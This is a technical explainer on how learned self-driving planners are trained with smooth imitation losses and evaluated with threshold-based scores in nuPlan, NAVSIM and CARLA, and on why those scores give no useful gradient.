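# Non-differentiable driving metrics as training objectives, and where smooth substitutes for them fail

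## How learned planners are trained and how they are tested

The planner in a self-driving car is the software that keeps deciding which path to follow next and at what speed. Engineers long built planners from handwritten rules or hand-tuned cost functions, but more recently many have trained neural networks on recordings of human driving. For both kinds, evaluators check whether the car hit anything, left the road, made progress and stayed within limits on braking and swerving, then combine the results into a score. This score changes in jumps, because a car either touches the one in front or does not, but the standard method for training neural networks needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Most researchers therefore train a planner on a smooth substitute and compute the score only afterwards. The substitute and the score can rank planners differently, and researchers are increasingly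 trying to improve the substitute or do without it.

### What goes in and what comes out

A planner outputs a trajectory, which is a timed list of positions and headings for the ego vehicle (the car the planner drives). The list usually covers the next four to eight seconds.

Planners take different inputs. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, describes the task in nuPlan, a driving dataset and simulator from the company Motional. The planner receives two seconds of past observations, a goal position and the stretches of road that lead there, and it must return an eight-second trajectory. The learned planners in the paper's experiments output two poses a second, so each plan is a list of sixteen poses. The observations are already processed into boxes around the surrounding vehicles, pedestrians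 and cyclists, and they come with a detailed map.

An end-to-end planner skips that processing and works directly from sensor data. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such planners, provides images from eight cameras, a point cloud from laser scanners (lidar), the car's speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, straight or right. From these inputs, the planner must produce a four-second trajectory.

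### Training by imitation

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, researchers choose a loss, a single number that is large when the output is bad and small when it is good. Gradient descent then lowers the loss step by step. For each weight $w$ the computer works out the slope $\partial L/\partial w$, meaning how fast the loss $L$ would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction:

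$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

A toy planner with one weight, $w$, predicts that the car will travel $10w$ metres in the next second. The human driver in the recording travelled 9 metres. If the loss is the squared error $(10w-9)^2$, a weight of 1 gives a loss of 1 and a slope of 20. A step with learning rate 0.001 moves the weight to 0.98, which changes the prediction to 9.8 metres and reduces the loss to 0.64. Further steps bring the prediction closer to 9. If the slope had been zero at the start, the weight would have stayed at 1 however bad the prediction was.

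The toy planner is also an example of imitation learning, in which a planner learns to reproduce recorded trajectories. Real versions need many hours of recorded driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the nuPlan dataset, which contains 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore by operators who were told to drive naturally and safely. Dauner and colleagues drew 177,435 training samples from it. They trained two of their networks, PlanCNN and Urban Driver, for 100 passes over those samples with an L1 loss, which adds up the absolute differences between the planned and recorded values. That loss has no term for collisions, road edges or comfort, so if a network learns to avoid other cars, it does so because the human drivers avoided them.

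### Open loop and closed loop

There are two ways to test a trained planner. In open-loop evaluation, the planner produces a trajectory from a recorded moment and an evaluator scores it, but the plan never changes what the planner sees next. In nuPlan's open-loop mode, for instance, the ego vehicle repeats the human's drive while the planner keeps proposing trajectories, and the score measures how closely they match the human's.

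In closed-loop evaluation the planner drives. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, write the process as two equations:

$$u_t = \pi(z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = \Phi(z_t, u_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is all the information the planner has at time $t$, $\pi$ is the planner, $u_t$ is its plan, and $\Phi$ is the simulator, which carries out the plan and produces the next observation. An open-loop test of a single plan uses only the first equation.

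Errors can accumulate under the second equation. Suppose a planner drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb. Its next observation comes from a position that the human driver never occupied. The network trained on few such positions, so its next plan may be worse. Karnchanachari and colleagues use the standard term, covariate shift, for the way a planner's own mistakes take it out of the situations it trained on. An open-loop test cannot reveal this problem because it returns the planner to the human's position every time.

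Closed-loop tests also have drawbacks. Their steps must run in sequence, and a camera-based planner needs images from viewpoints that no camera recorded. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* that 3D artists and engineers build most simulators by hand, which limits how realistic and varied the scenes look.

### One trajectory on its way to a score

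In nuPlan's closed-loop mode, a planner returns an eight-second trajectory. A tracking controller compares this plan with the car's present state and computes the steering and acceleration to follow it. The simulator uses these commands to move the car instead of placing it directly on the planned positions. The usual controller is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which keeps a weighted sum of squared tracking errors and control effort small. nuPlan puts no physical requirement on the planned poses, so a planner could in principle return a trajectory in which the car slides sideways or jumps ahead. Karnchanachari and colleagues say they require a controller to keep the motion feasible and to stop participants from cheating.

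The steering and acceleration then go into a simple vehicle model. The kinematic bicycle model treats the car as one front and one rear wheel joined by a rod of length $\ell$. With speed $v$, heading $\theta$ and steering angle $\delta$, the car moves according to

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{\ell}\tan\delta$$

A car that obeys these equations moves only in the direction it faces, and it cannot turn while standing still.

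The controller and the vehicle model smooth the plan, sometimes heavily. Zhu and colleagues measured this for one version of the end-to-end planner ReCogDrive after reinforcement learning. The planned trajectories reached an average peak acceleration of 2.84 m/s², but the forward acceleration of the simulated car peaked at only 1.20 m/s². The first figure covers acceleration in any direction, so the two are not strictly comparable. The comfort part of the score depends on the simulated motion, so a jerky plan can pass.

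Under log replay, other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does. If the planner brakes earlier than the human did, the recorded car behind may drive into it. *NuPlan* (2021), the first paper on the benchmark, cites earlier work in which this kind of artefact caused the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation. But log replay gives every planner identical traffic, and *Closing the Loop* (2025), a comparison of motion-prediction models inside nuPlan, uses it for that reason.

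Simulated traffic can instead react to the planner. nuPlan's reactive vehicles follow the centre of their lane and set their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that accelerates a car towards a desired speed and slows it as the gap to the car in front closes. Pedestrians and cyclists stay on log replay because their behaviour is hard to model. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that planners which use the IDM themselves may have an unfair advantage in this traffic. *nuPlan-R* (2025) supports this concern, as the advantage of rule-based planners did not carry over when learned vehicles replaced the IDM ones.

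At the next time step, the planner receives the new state of the car and its surroundings and plans again. It plans ten times a second, so a fifteen-second nuPlan scenario takes about 150 plans, and the car follows only the first tenth of a second of each. When the scenario ends, the evaluator computes the score from the motion the simulator recorded.

### Four benchmarks

Most of the published results on learned planners come from nuPlan, NAVSIM, and two test suites that run in a simulator called CARLA.

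| Benchmark | Loop | What the planner sees | Other road users | One test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | open or closed | object boxes and a map | log replay, or reacting vehicles | 15 seconds |
| NAVSIM | open | recorded sensor data | log replay | one 4-second plan |
| NAVSIM v2 | open, in two stages | recorded, then pre-rendered images | reacting vehicles; the rest on log replay | one 4-second plan per stage |
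| CARLA Leaderboard | closed | simulated sensors | simulated, reacting | a long route |
| Bench2Drive | closed | simulated sensors | simulated, reacting | a route of about 150 metres |

NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The planner produces one plan from a single moment of real driving. An LQR controller and a bicycle model then carry out that plan at ten steps a second for four seconds, against replayed traffic. Because the car's motion is simulated, the evaluator can check for collisions and road departures instead of measuring distance to the human driver's path. The test is still open-loop, since the planner cannot respond to what happens during the simulation. Dauner and colleagues also removed the easy scenes from NAVSIM. A planner that only held its speed and heading scored 79 out of 100 on the unfiltered data and 22 on the filtered scenes.

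The second version of NAVSIM adds a test of recovery. Before any planner runs, Cao and colleagues rebuild each scene in three dimensions from its recorded images and render it from a grid of positions around where the human driver was four seconds later. The planner first plans from the real images, then from each rendered view. The closer a rendered view is to the end of the planner's first trajectory, the more it counts. *CodeWAM* (2026) reports that the released code weights views in proportion to $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance from that endpoint and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ m². A view half a metre from the endpoint therefore gets about 29 per cent of the weight of a view at the endpoint, and a view one metre away gets less than 1 per cent. Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the two-stage score and nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared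 with 0.83 for a single-stage score.

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues built CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator, to train and test driving systems (*CARLA*, 2017). On its public Leaderboard, the planner receives a route as a series of points, sometimes hundreds of metres apart, and has to drive it. A run ends early if, for example, the planner strays more than 30 metres from the route or does nothing for 180 simulated seconds (CARLA, *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*). The 20 official validation routes are long, averaging 12.4 kilometres (*PlanT 2.0*, 2025).

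When a planner fails on a long route, it is hard to tell which situation caused the failure. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) splits the task into 220 short routes in CARLA, five for each of 44 traffic scenarios. Its training recordings come from an expert driving program rather than human drivers. CARLA accepts steering, throttle and brake commands, so a planner that outputs trajectories needs its own controller to convert them, and a poor conversion can make the car drive badly even when the plan is good.

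### The number minimised and the number reported

Dauner and colleagues trained their nuPlan networks to reduce the L1 distance to the human path, then reported closed-loop scores. No part of the training computed whether the car would hit an obstacle. This approach is common in the field, but *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation between distance to the human path and closed-loop score across seven planners.

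In machine learning, the quantity that stands in for the real objective during training is called a surrogate loss. Grosse's *Lecture 1, Part 3* defines it as a loss we trust less than the one we care about but can optimise more easily. The textbook case is classification. Suppose a network classifies images by whether they contain a pedestrian, and its designers care about accuracy, the share of images it gets right. On one image it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30, which counts as an error because it is below one half. A small change in the weights raises the probability to 0.31. The answer is still wrong and the accuracy is unchanged, so the slope is zero and gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust the weights.

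Cross-entropy, the usual surrogate, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. In the same example, it falls from 1.20 to 1.17, and its slope gives the right direction for training. In *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaeger and Geiger (2023) stress that a step function's jumps are a smaller problem than its derivative, which is zero almost everywhere. They call such functions non-differentiable too, and the driving literature generally uses the word in the same loose way.

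In classification, substituting cross-entropy for accuracy is fairly safe. With two classes, a wrong answer means that the correct one received a probability of at most one half, so every error adds at least 0.69 to the total cross-entropy. An average cross-entropy of 0.069 therefore guarantees an error rate of 10 per cent or less. Jaeger and Geiger also tested the substitution in practice, on a standard set of small images. A network trained with cross-entropy reached 95.1 per cent accuracy, and one trained to predict directly which answer would earn the accuracy reward reached 95.4 per cent.

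A small distance between a planned path and a human path does not guarantee that the planner avoids collisions, unless that distance is zero. Half a metre of error is harmless on an empty road but may cause a crash beside a parked lorry. A driving score also depends on many thresholds, whereas classification accuracy depends on one, and the planner's output passes through the simulator's controller and vehicle model before any of those thresholds are applied.

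## How collision, comfort and overall scores are computed, and why they give no gradient

The scores of nuPlan, NAVSIM and NAVSIM v2 share one design. When a simulation ends, the evaluator has the car's position, heading and speed at every tenth of a second. A four-second NAVSIM plan produces 41 such states, according to *FlowR2A* (2026), a paper on a learned planner. From these states, a map and the boxes around other road users, the evaluator computes several sub-scores between 0 and 1. It takes a weighted average of some sub-scores and multiplies it by the others, called gates, so a zero in any gate makes the whole score zero.

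### Collisions and fault

The collision test treats every road user as a rectangle seen from above. If the ego vehicle's rectangle overlaps another at any time step, the test counts a collision. The evaluator then checks whether the planner was at fault, because a replayed car may hit the ego vehicle even when the planner made no mistake.

The official nuPlan documentation sorts collisions into five types, three of which can count against the planner. The planner is at fault if it hits something stationary, hits a moving road user with its front bumper, or has a side-on collision when its rectangle is not wholly inside one lane, for instance during a lane change. It keeps its full score if another car hits it from behind or while it is standing still. NAVSIM has almost the same rules but also counts side-on collisions in intersections as the planner's fault.

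The collision sub-score is 1 if there was no at-fault collision and 0.5 after one with an object such as a traffic cone. It is 0 after at-fault collisions with two or more objects, or with any vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. nuPlan also measures the severity of each at-fault collision by how much speed the car lost, but this doesn't affect the score, so scraping another car in a car park and hitting one at 50 km/h both give 0.

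### Road edges, direction and traffic lights

The drivable-area sub-score is 0 if any corner of the ego rectangle leaves the mapped road surface at any time step, and 1 otherwise. nuPlan lets a corner stray by up to 0.3 metres because the rectangle is slightly larger than the real car. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* mentions no such tolerance and notes that the oversized rectangle makes some human drivers appear to leave the road. On the unfiltered recordings, human drivers failed this test in 3 per cent of frames.

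nuPlan's evaluator scores driving direction by how far the car travels against traffic within any one second. Up to 2 metres scores 1, more than 6 metres scores 0, and anything between scores 0.5. A car driving on the wrong side of the road at 7 km/h therefore scores 1. The updated first version of NAVSIM computes this sub-score but gives it no weight.

nuPlan has one more gate, which requires the planner to make at least 20 per cent of the human driver's progress. Without it, a car that never set off could collect most of the available points.

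NAVSIM v2 adds a traffic-light gate, which is 0 if any corner of the car enters an area that a red light has closed. Dauner and colleagues had tried a similar test in the first version but dropped it because errors in the recorded light states often made human drivers appear to run red lights.

### Time to collision

Time to collision is how long the ego vehicle and another road user would take to touch if both kept their present speed and heading. From every state of the drive, nuPlan's evaluator moves both rectangles forward in steps of 0.1 seconds, up to three seconds ahead, and records when they first overlap. The sub-score is 1 if the smallest value from the whole drive is above 0.95 seconds, and 0 otherwise.

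NAVSIM uses a threshold of 0.9 seconds and steps of 0.3 seconds, so its evaluator in effect checks whether the ego vehicle would be touching something 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 seconds later. Both benchmarks ignore vehicles behind the ego vehicle.

Under nuPlan's time-to-collision definition, a car that closes on the one in front at 2 m/s fails once the gap is below 1.9 metres. If the two cars travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite however small the gap, so steady tailgating passes.

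### Progress and speed

Progress varies continuously. In nuPlan it is the distance the planner covers along the route, divided by the distance the human driver covered and capped at 1.

NAVSIM instead divides by an estimate of how far a car could safely have travelled. It bases this estimate on 15 candidate trajectories from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner at the core of the winning entry in nuPlan's 2023 competition. The candidates combine three positions in the lane with five target speeds. In NAVSIM's training scenes, human drivers cover only 88 per cent of the estimated distance on average. Their recorded driving scores 94.9 out of 100 there, and nearly all of the lost points are due to lack of progress.

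nuPlan also has a continuous sub-score for speeding:

$$\text{SC} = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{1}{2.23\,T}\int_0^T \max(0,\,v-v_{\text{limit}})\,dt\right)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the scenario in seconds, and 2.23 m/s is about 5 miles per hour. A car that stays 1 m/s above the limit throughout scores 0.55.

### Comfort

For comfort, nuPlan's evaluator computes seven quantities, including the strongest acceleration and braking, the fastest turning, and the largest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). It compares each with a bound taken from recordings of expert driving. The sub-score is 1 if all seven stay within their bounds and 0 if any exceeds its bound, even for a tenth of a second. NAVSIM applies the same test to its four-second simulation.

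Planners failed this part of the score in only 0.14 per cent of the NAVSIM cases that Zhu and colleagues evaluated, so in practice it is nearly constant.

NAVSIM v2 replaces the comfort test with two others. *Supplementary Material for Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a history comfort test that adds the human driver's last 1.5 seconds of motion to the start of the plan, so that a jolt at the handover counts. The extended comfort test compares each plan with the one the planner made a moment earlier and fails the pair if acceleration, jerk or turning differ too much. The extended test is much harder to pass. PDM-Closed had the highest total on the NAVSIM v2 leaderboard in March 2026 but passed it in only 36 per cent of first-stage scenes.

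Cao and colleagues also added a lane-keeping test. Outside intersections, a car fails if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two continuous seconds.

### From sub-scores to a total

The three benchmarks combine these sub-scores as follows. A number is a weight in the average, and a dash means the sub-score does not affect the total.

| Sub-score | CLS (nuPlan) | PDMS (NAVSIM) | EPDMS (NAVSIM v2) |
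|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | gate | gate | gate |
| Drivable area (DAC) | gate | gate | gate |
| Driving direction (DDC) | gate | – | gate |
| Making progress (MP) | gate | – | – |
| Traffic lights (TLC) | – | – | gate |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Progress (EP) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Speed limit (SC) | 4 | – | – |
| Comfort (C) | 2 | 2 | – |
| Lane keeping (LK) | – | – | 2 |
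| History comfort (HC) | – | – | 2 |
| Extended comfort (EC) | – | – | 2 |

nuPlan's closed-loop score (CLS) for one scenario is

$$\text{CLS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{MP}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+4\,\text{SC}+2\,\text{C}}{16}$$

NAVSIM's Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), named after the family of planners to which PDM-Closed belongs, is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

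The extended version (EPDMS) in NAVSIM v2 is

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

EPDMS also automatically gives the planner 1 on any sub-score where the human driver scored 0 in the same scene. In one scene, a truck hid a green light that the dataset recorded as red, so the human driver seemed to run a red light. In another, the driver safely passed close to a stationary car in a narrow turn but failed the time-to-collision test. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may also excuse real mistakes, since human driving is not always safe.

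In NAVSIM v2, the evaluator multiplies the EPDMS of the first plan by the weighted average EPDMS of the plans made from rendered views. A planner that scores 0.9 in the first stage and 0.6 in the second gets 0.54. Cao and colleagues also tried averaging the two stages, but the product agreed better with closed-loop scores. *CodeWAM* reports that the released code computes this product for both the current and the preceding moment of each scene, then takes the mean.

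Two EPDMS scores may not be comparable. The paper on Hydra-MDP++, an earlier planner, introduced the name for a score with different weights. Some researchers also report a one-stage EPDMS on NAVSIM's original test scenes, a practice Cao and colleagues discourage.

The formulas apply to single scenes, and the benchmark reports the average over scenes. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against putting averaged sub-scores into the PDMS formula. For example, Wang and colleagues list average sub-scores for a planner called SparseDriveV2 of 98.5 for collisions, 98.4 for drivable area, 95.0 for time to collision, 88.6 for progress and at least 99.9 for comfort. The formula turns these into 90.3, but the planner's PDMS is 92.0. Failures tend to occur together, since a car that hits another usually fails the time-to-collision test as well, and applying the formula to averages penalizes the same scene twice.

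### The Driving Score

CARLA's main metric also multiplies, but over a whole route. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the Driving Score of a route as the percentage completed times a penalty for infractions. Wang and colleagues write the version for Bench2Drive as

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

where $n$ is the number of routes, $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completed, and each infraction $j$ contributes a factor $p_{ij}$. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores $100 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 = 42$.

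Driving too slowly can also multiply the score by 0.70. Some researchers include this penalty, while others report speed separately and allow more time for the route. The planner Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under the first protocol and 73.86 under the second.

The multiplying penalty created an incentive to stop early. A planner that drives 60 per cent of a route without an infraction scores 60 points. If it finishes the route but hits one vehicle, it also scores 60, and if it hits two, it scores 36. CARLA found that some participants were looking for the best moment to stop, and replaced the multiplying penalty on its Leaderboard with a linear one.

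### A worked example

Suppose a planner drives past a parked van with half a metre to spare. It stays on the road, covers 90 per cent of the reference distance, and passes the time-to-collision and comfort tests. Its PDMS is $(5 + 4.5 + 2)/12 = 0.958$. Changing one thing at a time gives these results:

| Change | PDMS |
|---|---|
| None | 11.5/12 = 0.958 |
| Jerk slightly exceeds its bound | 9.5/12 = 0.792 |
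| Time to collision falls below 0.9 seconds | 6.5/12 = 0.542 |
| The car overlaps the van by a few centimetres | 0 |

Now suppose the planner passes the van with 1 centimetre to spare instead of 50. If the car drives parallel to the van, its projected path does not touch it, so the time-to-collision test still passes and the score is still 0.958. As a function of the clearance $c$, the score is

$$\text{PDMS}(c) = \begin{cases} 0.958 & c > 0 \\ 0 & c < 0 \end{cases}$$

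PDMS gives the same score to a plan that leaves a 50-centimetre gap and one that leaves a smaller gap, though a human passenger would much prefer the first. It also penalises a 2-centimetre overlap as heavily as a 40-centimetre one.

### Why the slope is zero

The function above has no derivative at $c = 0$, but this is not what makes training on the score difficult. The chance that a planner lands exactly on an isolated point is negligible. Many neural networks use $\max(0, x)$, which also has no derivative at zero, and gradient descent works well with it because its slope is 1 for $x > 0$.

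Jaeger and Geiger stress that the main problem is the zero slope everywhere except at the jumps in the score. The derivative of PDMS with respect to clearance is 0 whether the car is 50 centimetres from the van, 1 centimetre from it or overlapping it.

The chain rule shows how this zero wipes out everything else. Let $w$ be a weight of the network, $d$ a measured quantity such as the smallest time to collision, $h$ the threshold function that turns $d$ into a sub-score $s = h(d)$, and $G$ the formula that combines the sub-scores. Then the effect of $w$ on the score through $d$ is

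$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial s}\cdot h'(d)\cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial w}$$

Zhu and colleagues use the first two factors to explain why a score may not change when the driving does. The first factor is zero if the formula omits the sub-score, as PDMS omits driving direction. For time to collision, the first factor is 5/12 while the gates are open. But the second factor, $h'(d)$, is zero on both sides of the threshold, so the product is zero even if the third factor is large and correctly indicates which weights would keep the car further from others.

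The correct derivative is zero, so better software for computing derivatives would not help. Estimating the slope by shifting the plan and rescoring it gives a result that depends almost entirely on the size of the shift. At a clearance of 1 centimetre, moving the plan 1 millimetre closer leaves the score unchanged, but moving it 2 centimetres closer loses 0.958 points, which suggests a slope of about 48 per metre. Averaging the score over many random variations of the plan does give a usable slope, but it takes many simulations.

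### The slope that remains

PDMS is not completely flat, because progress is continuous. Its slope with respect to progress is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{PDMS}}{\partial\,\text{EP}} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5}{12}$$

When both gates equal 1, the slope of PDMS with respect to progress is 0.417, and the other sub-scores contribute nothing to the gradient. A planner that followed this gradient would therefore learn only to travel further.

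Suppose another van sticks out into the lane. The reference plan from PDM-Closed passes it by keeping a metre to the left, and covers 40 metres in four seconds. The learned planner stays in the middle of the lane and covers 36 metres, ending two metres short of the van at 1 m/s. Its score is again 0.958. Each extra metre would add $5/(12 \times 40)$, or about 0.01, so gradient descent lengthens the plan. At 37 metres the score is 0.969. Soon after that, the time-to-collision test fails and the score drops by 0.417. At 38 metres the car hits the van and the score is 0. The slope at 36 metres is the same as on an empty road, so it does not reflect the drop.

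When the planner collides, the gate is zero, so the progress gradient is zero as well. The planner therefore gets no gradient from scenes where it collides, which are the ones where it most needs correction. The progress gradient is also zero once the planner reaches the reference distance, because the progress score is capped at 1.

nuPlan's speed-limit term gives CLS a second slope, which pushes a speeding car to slow down. It does nothing below the limit, where a car can still be much too fast for the traffic around it. In the Driving Score, only route completion varies continuously. Its slope shrinks after a collision but does not vanish, since the penalty factors are above zero.

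### Other breaks between the weights and the score

Replacing each threshold with a smooth curve would not make the whole calculation smooth, because parts of it, such as the fault rules, depend on yes-or-no facts about the situation. In a side-on collision, a car whose rectangle is 1 centimetre over the lane line is at fault, but moving it 1 centimetre sideways can change that. If another car is about to hit the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle can change its collision sub-score from 0 to 1 by stopping completely just before contact. A smooth measure of the distance between rectangles does not capture either rule.

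Time to collision has a further problem because the evaluator keeps only the smallest value. If $\tau_k(t)$ is the time to collision with road user $k$ at time $t$, the measured quantity is

$$d = \min_{t,\,k}\ \tau_k(t)$$

Even without the threshold, the gradient of $d$ depends on one road user at one moment. If a cyclist is 1.0 seconds away and a lorry 1.1 seconds away, the gradient depends only on the cyclist. A gradient step that gives the cyclist more room may move the car towards the lorry, and the next step may move it back. The comfort test has a similar problem. It uses the largest value of each quantity over the drive, so the gradient for each quantity depends on one moment.

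Many planners also rate several candidate trajectories and output the highest-rated one. A small change in the planner's weights usually doesn't change which candidate is chosen, so the choice has zero gradient. When it does, the output jumps to a different trajectory. The score itself may not identify a single best candidate. In 274 of 450 scenes, Zhu and colleagues found that several candidates from DiffusionDrive v2, a planner trained with reinforcement learning, tied for the highest PDMS even though their headings wobbled by different amounts.

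The exemption rule in EPDMS adds another flat region. Where the human driver failed a test, the planner's sub-score is 1 whatever it does.

### Why the designers chose hard rules

Evaluating a finished planner does not require a gradient, and hard rules have advantages for this purpose. Dauner and colleagues made collisions and road departures gates because they regard avoiding them as imperative, whereas progress and comfort are goals that a planner can trade against each other. If collision were another term of weight 5 in the average, a plan that ran into a car but earned full marks for progress and comfort would still score 7/17, or 0.41. A planner could then make up for crashes by driving faster, which a gate prevents because no amount of progress can compensate for a crash in the same scene.

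This also resembles a real drive, where one crash usually ends the trip however well the rest went. Cao and colleagues give a similar reason for multiplying the scores from the two stages of NAVSIM v2.

Hard rules are also easy to interpret. An average drivable-area score of 98.4 means the car left the road in 1.6 per cent of scenes, and an engineer can inspect those scenes to see what went wrong. An average smooth penalty of 0.03 could come from a few crashes or from many harmless approaches. nuPlan's documentation recommends comparing scores across types of scenario for this kind of diagnosis.

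The exact weights seem to matter less than the gates. Dauner and colleagues rescored the 2024 NAVSIM challenge, which had 143 teams, with equal weights for the averaged sub-scores, and the top three places did not change. Wang and colleagues compared PDMS with the Driving Score on Bench2Drive for eight planners, a small sample, and found a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. The product of the collision, drivable-area and progress sub-scores correlated equally well with the Driving Score.

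PDMS also began as a tool for a method that needs no gradient. PDM-Closed simulates its 15 candidates, scores each with nearly the same metric as PDMS, and drives the best one. The planner only has to find the highest-scoring candidate, and a step function can score a plan that hits the van below one that misses it.

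## Distance to the human driver's path as the default training loss

Most learned planners train on a loss that measures how far the planned positions lie from the positions the human driver reached. For a plan with $N$ positions $(\hat x_i, \hat y_i)$ and human positions $(x_i, y_i)$, the two common versions are

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(|\hat x_i - x_i| + |\hat y_i - y_i|\big), \qquad L_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big((\hat x_i - x_i)^2 + (\hat y_i - y_i)^2\big)$$

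A 2-metre miss adds twice as much loss as a 1-metre miss under L1 and four times as much under L2. Researchers also report displacement as a test result. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean straight-line distance in metres over the whole plan, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last position. The "L2 error" in many results tables is also an unsquared distance.

These losses are practical because following their gradient moves a plan back towards the human path, whereas a collision score is flat. They need no simulator, and any recording of a drive supplies the target. They also seem to reflect driving performance better than losses on the controls do. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) found that errors in the resulting trajectory agreed better with closed-loop success than errors in separate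 steering or acceleration commands did.

### Equal distances, unequal danger

Suppose a car on the human path has 40 centimetres between its right side and the kerb. One plan runs 50 centimetres to the left of that path, into empty lane, and another runs 50 centimetres to the right and mounts the kerb. Both plans have an L1 loss of 0.5 and an L2 loss of 0.25, but the second has a PDMS of zero.

The gradient for any single plan is sensible, since it points back to the human path. But a network never matches every recording exactly, and the loss penalises an error towards the kerb no more than an error of the same size towards the empty lane.

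The loss also penalises good plans that differ from the human's. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) shows a nuPlan scenario in which the rule-based IDM planner picks a different lane from the human driver. The planner stays on the road and earns a high closed-loop score, but its open-loop score is low because its plan is far from the human's recorded path.

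Both losses treat each position separately, so they don't penalise jerks and kinks between positions. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this on two end-to-end planners, VaVAM and UniAD, in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. At 44 per cent of VaVAM's planned positions, the implied acceleration, jerk or turning exceeded the simulator's limits. Smoothing each plan before it reached the controller, with its endpoint fixed, reduced VaVAM's average distance from the human path by 3 centimetres and increased UniAD's by 3 centimetres. VaVAM's closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6, and UniAD's from 27.8 to 37.3.

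In the same simulator, VaVAM's plans were a median of 1.2 metres from the human path in drives with a collision and 2.0 metres in completed drives. The scenes differed between the two groups, so this does not show that staying close to the human path causes crashes. But ranking these drives by distance would have tended to rate the ones with collisions as better.

### Averaging two good choices

Now suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide lane. Half of the human drivers pass 2 metres to its left and half pass 2 metres to its right, and nothing in the planner's input reveals which way a given driver went. If the planner outputs a sideways position $y$, with the obstacle at 0, its expected squared error is

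$$\tfrac12 (y-2)^2 + \tfrac12 (y+2)^2 = y^2 + 4$$

The minimum is at $y = 0$, so the L2-optimal path runs straight into the obstacle, a path no human took. The same can happen with timing. If half of the drivers pull out into a gap in traffic and half wait, the average plan is to creep into the junction.

L1 is better than L2 here but still unsafe. Its expected value is 2 at every position between the two human paths, so the loss does not distinguish a collision from a clean pass. If 60 per cent of drivers go left, the L1 optimum is the left-hand path, because the median minimises expected L1 loss. The L2 optimum moves only to 0.4 metres left of the obstacle's centre, where the car still crashes.

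A planner can avoid this averaging by predicting probabilities instead of a single path. For example, a network can train with cross-entropy to predict which of a fixed set of small movements the driver made. The network can then give each side of the obstacle a probability of one half, and the planner can choose one. Diffusion and flow-matching planners, which turn random noise into a trajectory, can also represent several choices. But Zhang and colleagues found a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results for such planners, so averaging cannot be the only cause.

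### How small errors grow

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard analysis of what happens when an imitator acts on its own. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in situations the expert encountered. One mistake can lead to a situation the expert never encountered, and in the worst case the imitator then goes wrong at every remaining step.

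A first mistake at step $t$ of a drive with $T$ steps therefore spoils up to $T - t + 1$ steps. Adding up the possibilities gives at most

$$\epsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\epsilon$$

If $J$ is the total cost of a drive and each step costs between 0 and 1, the theorem states that

$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

A nuPlan scenario has about 150 steps. If the planner makes a mistake on one step in a thousand and always recovers at once, the expected number of bad steps is 0.15. In the worst case above, the expected number is about 11, and doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples it.

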